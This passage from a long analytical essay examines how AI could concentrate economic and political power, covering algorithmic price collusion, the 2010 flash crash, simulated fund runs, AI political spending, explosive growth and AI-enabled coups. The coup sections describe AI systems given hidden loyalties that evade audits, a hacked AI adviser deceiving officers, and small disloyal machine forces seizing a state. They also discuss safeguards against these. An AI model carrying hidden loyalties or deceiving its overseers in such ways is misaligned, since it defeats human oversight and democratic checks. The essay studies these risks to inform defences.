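Tran and Yu warn against treating these results as evidence that LLM agents cannot collude. The models they trained were small, and they tested no agents with access to tools and no frontier models from companies other than OpenAI. Collusion is also not limited to simple Q-learning. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reviews several experiments in which neural networks also kept prices above the competitive level. The outcome seems to depend more on what the learners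 can observe, which opponents they train against and what earns them a reward than on whether they are "AI". Customers pay too much whether punishment or bias keeps prices high. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a better learning method can remove a bias but might make punishment more effective.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Collusion keeps a market calm, but automated traders can start a crash by responding to one another's orders. The best-known crash of this kind involved no machine learning.

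On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., according to a joint report by the two US market regulators, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

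By 2:45 p.m. few real buyers were left. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover even though the fund's program was still selling.

Individual shares went through a second collapse at about the same time. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because prices looked wrong, which left even fewer buyers. Some shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. Most prices were back to plausible levels by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. The Dow ended the day about 3% lower.

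Aldridge, summarising later research, writes that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it. US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home near London, who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. How much he contributed is still disputed. The episode shows that a few simple rules, each reasonable on its own, can together cause a crash within minutes. Prices recovered almost as quickly, and the episode does not show whether anyone could turn such a crash into lasting power.

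### A simulated run on a fund

Learning can cause a different kind of crash. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an ECB research bulletin from May that gives the researchers' own views, compared Q-learning agents with LLM agents as investors in a mutual fund. The full paper, *Ex Machina* (2026), sets out the rules. There are 50 investors, and 30 of them must decide whether to withdraw. Anyone who withdraws receives 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay for each withdrawal, because it sells in a hurry, and the remaining investors bear the loss. If $W$ investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

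$$\frac{50 - 1.25W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta,$$

where $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. At $\theta = 0.6$, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do. It is therefore sensible to stay if the others stay and to run if they run. Above about 0.77, staying is better whatever the others do.

The Q-learners handled this version well, all withdrawing when $\theta$ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. The researchers then added a risk of default, so that the fund's investments either doubled in value, with probability $\theta$, or became worthless. This left the average return unchanged, but the Q-learners now withdrew together even when $\theta$ was as high as about 0.85.

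The reason is similar to the learning bias in Dou and colleagues' market. In this simulation, each default lowered an agent's estimate of the value of staying by 10%. If an agent correctly values staying at 1.6 when $\theta$ is 0.8, five defaults in a row bring its estimate down to about 0.94, less than the certain 1 from withdrawing. The agent then withdraws and no longer sees what staying would have paid, except in random experiments that become rarer as training goes on. This excessive caution leaves all the fund's investors worse off, whereas it raised all the speculators' profits in Dou and colleagues' market.

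The LLM agents, all copies of DeepSeek's R1, stayed when the economy was strong, and the risk of default made almost no difference to them. When $\theta$ was between 0.5 and 0.77, only some of them withdrew, because they disagreed about whether the others would stay or run, even though they had all received identical instructions. When each agent received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of $\theta$, they all adopted the same kind of rule, which was to withdraw if the estimate fell below a certain level.

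Anand and colleagues attribute the contrast to the architecture of the two systems. Part of it may come from a difference in information, because the LLMs were given the payoff formula in their instructions, while the Q-learners had to learn the payoffs from experience. The LLMs also made only one decision, so they had no earlier losses to learn from. An LLM trained further on its trading results might learn some of the Q-learners' behavior, as Tran and Yu's small models learned fixed pricing rules.

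The Q-learners were less likely to all withdraw at once when they received different information about the economy. Some withdrew and others stayed, and this mixture persisted. Greater similarity between investors could therefore make runs more likely, and there is some evidence that investors in real markets are becoming more alike. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports on research by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen, who examined nearly one million holdings of institutional funds and found that portfolios had become more similar as AI spread through the industry, especially among the firms that used it most. Owners of similar portfolios may need to sell the same assets at the same time, although the similarity does not cause a crash by itself.

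In Danielsson's (2024) game-theoretic model, AI makes crises faster and more severe by acting through weaknesses that markets already have, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash. Speed and shared data help investors act together, whether they keep their money in or pull it out.

### The Bank of England's position

In an April 2025 report, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and make a shock worse by selling together. It also warned that a model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, without its managers intending this or even noticing it.

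Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, had described the same danger in a speech in May 2024. He called for extensive testing of trading systems based on deep learning, including tests alongside other such systems, and for strict limits on their losses and risks. The bubble-building speculators in Dou's simulations are the closest experimental match to what he described. They learned to create instability because it was profitable, though their market included traders they could exploit.

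In March 2026 the committee found that the adoption of AI did not yet pose a systemic risk. This is compatible with its earlier warning, which was about what more advanced and more widely used systems might do. The finding applies to current use and could quickly go out of date if firms gave AI agents more freedom to trade.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move. The best evidence for circuit breakers is the five-second pause in May 2010, since the futures price began to recover immediately afterwards. US regulators later added price limits for individual shares. They also tightened the rules for the whole market, which now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, stops again at 13% and closes for the day at 20%. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

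Trading halts can also prompt investors to sell earlier. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the circuit breaker's fourth day, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening. Investors had an incentive to sell before the next halt locked them in. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Automated traders could learn to anticipate a halt in the same way, and faster than human investors.

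Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers to curb mass withdrawals. A pause helps when buyers need time to return or investors need time to check the facts. But in their simulation, the Q-learners withdrew because of what they had learned over thousands of rounds, so they would presumably withdraw again when the pause ended. LLM agents might make better use of the time if they could collect different pieces of information.

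Some exchanges collect orders over a short interval and match them all at once, which removes the advantage of being a fraction of a second faster. This also delays prices, and Aldridge reports that shares in smaller companies in Taiwan became easier to trade and more accurately priced when the exchange stopped using this method in 2020.

A kill switch stops one firm's trading system and cancels its outstanding orders. European Union rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have one. It is most clearly useful when a single system is at fault. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A switch used in the first few minutes would have prevented most of the loss.

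It is less useful when many systems cause trouble at once. Someone must decide which to stop, perhaps within seconds, and a system that is buying during a panic may be the one holding up the price. Much of the damage to individual shares in May 2010 occurred after firms' systems had stopped by themselves. Danielsson therefore wants the authorities to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms, and emergency facilities that operate automatically. Support could then arrive as fast as the selling, but traders might take more risks if they could predict when it would come.

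Tacit collusion would trigger neither kind of control, because prices stay stable and no single order looks wrong. Tran and Yu's forced-defection test could detect it, but only with a working copy of the trading agents and a realistic replica of their market. A regulator would therefore need access to the firms' software.

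## Can economic gains from AI become political control?

AI can enrich the owner of a trading system that manipulates a market, a company that dominates the AI industry, or a country whose economy grows faster than its neighbours'. This wealth becomes political control only if it changes what officials, courts and armed forces do. How likely that is depends partly on which of these sources the wealth comes from.

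### Trading profits

Price impact limits what even a perfect forecaster can earn. Suppose a trader knows that a share will rise by 3%, and that buying $1 billion of it raises the average price paid by 1%. The profit is then 2%, or $20 million. Under the square-root law, a $4 billion order raises the average price by 2%, which leaves a profit of 1%, or $40 million. A $9 billion order raises it by 3% and earns nothing. The most profitable order is $4 billion, so a trader with $100 billion would earn no more from this forecast than one with $4 billion.

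Better forecasts help more than extra capital does. If the trader could foresee a 6% rise, the best order would be $16 billion and the profit $320 million, eight times as much. But few shares offer such a gain to one trader alone, and rivals with similar models would already have bought some of them. A fund can spread its money over many markets, though the people it trades against may leave if they keep losing.

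The profits are then held in accounts that other people run. Shares and bank deposits are entries in the records of brokers, banks and clearing houses, and a court or regulator can order these firms to freeze them. Exchanges can also change their rules. In January 1980, when the brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt held a large part of the world's tradable silver, US exchanges restricted new purchases. The price fell from about $50 an ounce to under $11 by late March, and the brothers could not meet their brokers' demands for cash. Even a nuclear-armed state can lose access to its assets, as Russia did in 2022 when Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves.

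Powers to freeze money are of little use if the authorities do not know who owns it, as with the Omegas' hidden companies in Tegmark's story, or if the owner has already spent it. Trading profits therefore seem most dangerous when they are used to fund something that is harder to freeze.

### Dominance of the AI industry

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from August, measured how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain was in July 2026. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent:

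$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and four equal firms score $4 \times 25^2 = 2{,}500$. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. US competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Largest share |
|---|---:|---:|---|
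| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 | 19% (one firm) |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | 63% (three firms) |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | 4,174 | 2.4 | about 57% (one firm) |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 8,100 | 1.2 | 90% (TSMC) |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | about 10,000 | 1.0 | 100% (ASML) |
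| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 9,804 | 1.0 | 99% (China) |

Frontier model developers, the companies that feature in most takeover stories, work in the least concentrated layer. Their concentration score is also the least certain, because it comes from OpenRouter, a single platform that passes users' requests to many models. When Akimitsu groups the developers by country instead of by firm, the score for producing frontier models rises above 5,500 on provisional 2026 data, because the United States and China make nearly all of them.

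A supplier near the top of the scale has power mainly because it can refuse to sell. If an input accounts for a share $\theta$ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by only about $\theta$%. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so a higher price barely matters, but a manufacturer cannot make the chip without it. China used this leverage when it put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

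No single firm or state holds all these chokepoints. TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and much of the mineral refining takes place in China. A developer that wanted to dominate the world would depend on all of them, and therefore on the governments that license their exports. Competition law can do little here, as Akimitsu points out, because the suppliers are under foreign or state control. For now, concentration in the supply chain helps states obstruct one another more than it helps any one company rule.

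The market for AI models could become less competitive. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that users can easily switch between models but would find it hard to leave an agent that knows their preferences and has access to their bank account, calendar and email. He expects Google, Meta and Microsoft to exploit this by bundling agents with services people already use, though he concedes that the market is still competitive. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that a few AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the financial gains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Concerns Grow Over AI Market Power Concentration and Systemic Risks*.

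### Buying political influence

Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power. The firm spends its profits to obtain favourable rules, and those rules protect its profits. The US midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence on how well political spending obtains favourable rules for AI companies.

Much of their election money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported after the vote that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and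 Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The opposing network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state-level contests, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear what Leading the Future gained. In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called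 her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Other figures look better for the industry. Rep. Ted Lieu's office published a count from before the general election in which 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost. This is weak evidence of influence, since a donor can get such a record by choosing likely winners. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. But donors may back safe winners to get a hearing from them later. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, told Scripps News (*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*) that the spending would pay off once the new Congress took office. Donors have an encouraging precedent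 in the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent heavily in 2024. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the sums were small, since $79 million is less than a tenth of one per cent of the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry invests in infrastructure. A company with far greater profits could spend a hundred times as much, though it might also provoke far more resentment, and its rivals could fund the other side, as they did in New York. Even a company that swayed a vote on regulation would be far from holding power that voters could not take back.

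### One economy outgrows the rest

A country could become dominant without buying anyone's support if its economy grew much faster than all the others. For example, a country with 25% of world output might grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The 30% figure comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), which defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

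At the start, the leader produces one unit for every three that the others produce. To reach 90% of world output it must produce nine for every one, a 27-fold change in the ratio. If the leader grows at rate $g$ and the others at rate $h$, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 27}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{1+g}{1+h}\right)} \text{ years}.$$

With $g = 0.30$ and $h = 0.03$, the leader needs about 14 years, and it passes half of world output in under five. If the others grow by 20% a year instead, the leader needs about 41 years. The gap between the growth rates matters much more than the leader's own growth rate, and the example assumes that the gap lasts.

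Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason why it might. If AI and robots can do nearly all human work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output, which gives

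$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is initial output and $k$ is a constant. An economy four times as large grows four times as fast, so the largest one leaves the others behind. Forethought calls the argument speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow together, like one large economy. The rest of the world could therefore form a bloc and outgrow a country with 25% of world output. The leader would first need more than half of world output, which Forethought thinks is plausible for the United States. A gain like Britain's in the industrial revolution would give the United States about 70%, and together with its allies it already has more than half.

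A leader that cut off trade would also lose inputs it cannot make, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought replies that the loss might be brief and would hurt everyone. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, each country's share of world output would stay the same. The leader could also use the threat of a cutoff to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a lead can widen even if everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose output at time $t$ is $e^{t^2}$ and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then about 20 times the size of the follower's at $t = 1$ and about 150 times at $t = 2$. The paper also lists ways to make a temporary lead permanent, such as buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, filing patents on a huge scale, or building solar farms in space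 before anyone else can.

### Copying and changes of leader

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Developing a technology is slow and expensive, while imitating it is often much easier, and companies in the leading country have strong reasons to sell abroad. For instance, Forethought expects that a German manufacturer would use American AI to build robots in its own factories, leaving the robots and much of the know-how in Germany. It concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from a US-led bloc that restricts exports to authoritarian states, or from a small group that has already taken over a government.

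The gap between AI developers is currently short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a capabilities index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models on this index by an average of four months. The lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

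To apply these lags to the growth example, suppose the other countries grow by 3% a year until they have copied the leader's technology, and by 30% a year from then on. The leader's share rises from 25% to about 26.5% if copying takes four months, or to just under 28% if it takes seven, and then stays there. To reach 90%, the leader would have to keep the others from copying it for 14 years.

The real delay would probably be longer than the gap between models. A country also needs chips, electricity and companies that know how to use AI, and export controls can block its access to some of these. Epoch's comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves.

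Developers also overtake one another quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. A company that replaces its own leading model adds to this count, but the lead also moves between companies. Google DeepMind took the record for reasoning models from OpenAI in March 2025 and lost it in April. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, so the turnover weakens the case that one company will pull away more than the case that one country will.

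### If AI does the research

Those who expect a widening lead reply that today's lags come from a period when humans did most of the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would grow so fast that a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. A seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress at ten times the normal pace, and 58 years at a hundred times. The first company to automate its research could also buy most of the world's computing capacity while it was ahead, and keep its best models for itself.

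Copying might speed up too if the followers had capable AI of their own, unless they fell so far behind that their systems could no longer understand what the leader was doing. Public data show no clear sign of runaway progress so far. Epoch AI describes the leading score as rising linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year. But this does not rule out a later acceleration, and a company might not release the models it used to speed up its own research.

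A company or country that leads in research still has to turn that into a lead in production. To change the ratio 27-fold in the growth example, the leader must double its output nearly five more times than everyone else. With a four-month lead, it would have to double its output about every 26 days while the others' output did not grow.

Factories do not grow like that today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that building a power station or a high-tech factory takes one to three years, not counting permits. In its example, automated factories that could copy themselves in two years, and used three quarters of their capacity to do so, would double in number about every two and a half years. That is 32% growth a year, close to the rate in the example above. According to Akimitsu's figures, a new US power plant waits about five years just for a grid connection. Much faster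 growth may be possible in principle, since fruit flies can double their mass in under a week, but nobody has built a machine that reproduces itself in a comparable way.

### A company against its government

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. It could not buy that much, because the world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion and even spending $1 trillion a year would be far too little. Instead, it would have to start with perhaps $1 trillion of equipment that could reproduce itself. If this doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, perhaps before a rival caught up.

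Forethought estimated that physical capital would double about once a year at first. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to less than $2 trillion in nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible than it had thought, because AI might already have improved far beyond human level by the time the company began to build.

Factories are also easier to find than trading profits. A government can tax them, refuse them permits, cut off their power or seize them, and it would have strong national security reasons to do so if a company's industrial strength began to rival its own. Countries would have similar reasons to act against a rival state, and Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that they would use force to stop the leading one. A large economy does not guarantee safety from force. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced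 about a third of the world's output in 1820, roughly six times Britain's share. China lost a war to Britain two decades later.

A company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor. But it has no army or courts, unlike the East India Company, which ruled much of India. It would have to keep its government from intervening for the months or years it spent building. Forethought expects it to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government dependent on its services. If all of that failed, it could keep its factories only by taking control of the government.

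## Could a small group use AI to seize a state?

A company, general or president who wanted to seize power illegally would need soldiers, police officers and civil servants to obey, and they could refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials and so take away their chance to refuse.

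### Ruling without other people

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. People in these positions sometimes refuse orders they think wrong, and a ruler who expects a refusal may never give the order. If machines did the same work and obeyed one person, this check would disappear. Someone who seized power this way could later replace even the allies who had helped.

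Forethought's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Forethought does not claim that a small group could seize a state with today's AI, and its argument does not depend on AI being misaligned.

The report identifies three risk factors, which favour different people. One is AI loyal to whoever leads an institution. This mainly helps heads of state and senior officers, who already have the authority to demand obedience. A president who commands the armed forces could plausibly insist that military robots follow presidential orders. If designers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, the robots may carry out some illegal orders.

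An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the army or the public while working for someone else. Hidden loyalties are more useful to the executives of AI companies, who control how their systems develop. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system such a loyalty without anyone noticing, because many people would be involved. It expects this to become easier once AI does most of the work of building AI.

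Executives or senior officials with exclusive access to the most capable AI systems could plan, persuade and design weapons with far better tools than their opponents had, even if the armed forces used no AI.

With these advantages, a group could seize power in a familiar way or a new one. The familiar way is an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on the office. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview. He regards executive coups as rare but a real danger even in established democracies, where military coups hardly ever happen. AI could help such a leader win elections, find legal loopholes and watch opponents, with fewer officials in a position to object. The new way is to control enough military machines to use force without soldiers. The machines might obey the group's leader openly or have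 a hidden loyalty, or the group might hack them. The group might also secretly build its own force, which today would involve too many people to stay hidden.

### Apex AI in five steps

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers a fictional scenario that it calls very stylised. In 2029 a US company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. Its rivals follow within months. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 executives from Apex and another company, Paradox, are steering every major decision. The five steps from Musk's hypothetical, set out at the start, help to separate evidence from assumption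 in this scenario.

Some evidence supports the capability step. The scenario needs AI that can take over research, and 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. They gave the same chance of AI automating all occupations only by 2116, so the answers depend heavily on the wording. The scenario also needs AI that can favour Apex without anyone noticing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes small research models built with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. Auditors who could only question the models rarely detected it, though checks of the training data worked better. This loyalty was narrow and appeared only under certain conditions, whereas Apex's systems would have to serve its interests across thousands of different decisions while experts looked for signs of bias.

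Access depends on the government's choices. Forethought notes that a US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, so a merger of the leading developers is at least under discussion. The scenario also assumes that the government would let one company supply its own overseer with security, analysis and advice.

In the scenario, the effect appears in 2032, when the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox. The council's economic models predict collapse, people's personal AI assistants defend the merger, and the proposal fails. The scenario assumes this outcome, but a real president would also hear from economists, rival companies and members of Congress who had reasons to doubt the models.

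In the 80,000 Hours scenario, lasting control depends on money as well as advice. AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032, so the government depends less on its citizens' work. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals often become less accountable. The comparison supports the idea that accountability would tend to fall, but not that it would fall as fast as in the scenario. The US economy also triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. For that to happen, it would have to grow 20% a year even if the growth started in 2029, and the technology would have to stay in the US.

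In the scenario, correction fails because the two companies' systems filter what everyone reads and hears. This is the least supported step. The scenario doesn't mention courts or explain why foreign governments and news organisations would fail to notice or make themselves heard. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours suggests that elections might be too infrequent to keep up with fast technological change.

In the story, the executives could seize the council by force but never need to, so there is no coup. 80,000 Hours also concedes that a coup would not complete the process, because no single institution today, not even the US government, makes all the important decisions.

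### What decides a real coup

For *Seizing Power*, his book on military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh assembled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers will do. He rejects the views that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

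A small example shows why. Suppose an officer gains 10 by ending up on the winning side, loses 10 by ending up on the losing side, and gains another 2 for backing the side he prefers, whoever wins. He prefers the government, and he thinks the coup will succeed with probability $p$. Backing the coup is worth $10p - 10(1-p)$ to him, and backing the government is worth $10(1-p) - 10p + 2$. He joins the coup if

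$$20p - 10 > 12 - 20p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.55.$$

An officer who prefers the coup will join it if its chance of success seems higher than 0.45. This officer and one who prefers the government will nearly always make the same choice, because both care far more about being on the winning side than about who governs.

Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They seize the broadcasters and announce that they have already won. If the officers believe this, they obey, and the claim becomes true. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they have the connections to make the claim credible. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had much stronger forces than their opponents. But *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread reports that soldiers were deserting the coup. The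 plotters called off their attack on parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey.

Orbach, a historian, accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers had support among the generals until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Soldiers regarded him as divine, so his order decided the outcome. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station and announced their victory, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh attributed the failure to how the plotters carried out the coup. They had a newsreader present an anonymous statement, which lacked credibility, and shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken on it.

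The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, raises a problem with Singh's theory. Singh cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana as evidence for the power of messages, but the attempt collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, and their loyalty mattered more than what they had heard. Rabinowitz also suggests that a regime's popularity may determine whether plotters can send a convincing message.

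### If the soldiers are machines

A robot acts on its training and its orders and, unlike an officer, gains nothing by being on the winning side. If the Soviet plotters had commanded obedient machines, they would not have had to fear a mutiny. Machines might also make coups bloodier. Singh's interviews suggest that most coups involve little fighting because officers do not want to lose their own soldiers in a hopeless cause or shoot at fellow soldiers, and neither reason applies to a commander of drones.

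Davidson applies Singh's theory to a partly disloyal force. He thinks a plotter might need only about 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A seemingly cautious rule that machines stay out of any dispute over who governs could therefore let a small disloyal force take over the country. But if the machines had to defend the lawful government, they would need to work out which side that was, perhaps from contradictory court rulings and false reports. Deception could then decide the outcome, much as it does with human officers.

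Human soldiers would still matter as long as militaries employed them. They would watch the machines as well as one another, and seeing a column of robots obey the plotters might convince them more than any announcement that the coup would succeed. Forethought imagines a conspirator hacking an AI adviser that most officers use and having it tell them all that the coup has broad support. Singh's work suggests that this trick has a limit, because an officer must also believe that his colleagues have heard the same news and will act on it. Singh told On the Media that Twitter is a poor substitute for a broadcast because it spreads information privately. Private advice from an AI system would have the same weakness unless everyone knew that everyone else relied on it.

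In a close parallel to the Japanese case, the emperor's role would belong to whichever authority the machines' designers had trained them to obey. The struggle that decides a coup might then happen years earlier, when officials write the requirements for the machines and engineers test them. Legislators and auditors would have more time to object than an officer has on the night of a coup, but only if they could find out whom the machines really obeyed.

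### Slow armies, courts and crowds

Critics can reply that armed forces buy equipment slowly, test it for years and use several suppliers, so no one would gain control of an automated army unnoticed. Forethought accepts that militaries will be cautious, but answers that competition with a rival or a sudden crisis could rush them, and that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly proposes that conflicts short of a war between great powers could lead decision-makers to give military AI riskier permissions, such as access to sensitive data. It presents this as a hypothesis and says evidence is needed both that such conflicts cause fear and that fear leads to wider permissions. Having several suppliers would offer little protection if they all used the same developer's AI to design their products.

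The public can also resist after a coup. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which widespread dissatisfaction led the soldiers to give way to a more democratic government. He replies that sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refused to cooperate. Replacing them would take far more automation than the coup itself. A modest number of robots might surround a parliament, but a ruler who faced a general strike would need machines to run hospitals, farms, ports and power stations. If a coup came before such machines existed, the plotters could hold the capital and still be unable to govern. Public resistance becomes less effective as machines take over more of the economy, and it offers little protection against a leader who keeps public support while removing checks one at a time.

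Courts, too, rely on officials and police officers to carry out their rulings. Forethought imagines a president who replaces officials with loyal AI, and judges who allow it under pressure.

### Safeguards and who controls them

Forethought argues that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone stage a coup or insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system. It also argues that no single person should be able to command enough military machines to seize power. Orders to a large force might need several officers' approval, and an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment could stop the machines in an emergency. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

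Other measures apply to the companies. Independent auditors would examine the models, the training data and the code, and security rules would restrict even the chief executive. Employees, legislators from all major parties and outside experts would learn what the most capable systems can do, and many of them would have access to those systems.

Such safeguards can centralise control. Forethought acknowledges that if machines deferred completely to a committee that interpreted their rules, the committee could stage a coup. A single national AI project might keep dangerous technology from terrorists and foreign states, but it would leave the country with one supplier and no equally capable outsider to check its work. Forethought therefore advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary. Restricting access to a single model raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In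 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave selected companies access so that they could repair weaknesses in important software. This helped defenders, but it also let one private company choose which of them got access.

A leader who wants to seize power might abolish the safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. It adds that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, a claim tested by a dispute in 2026.

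### Anthropic and the Pentagon

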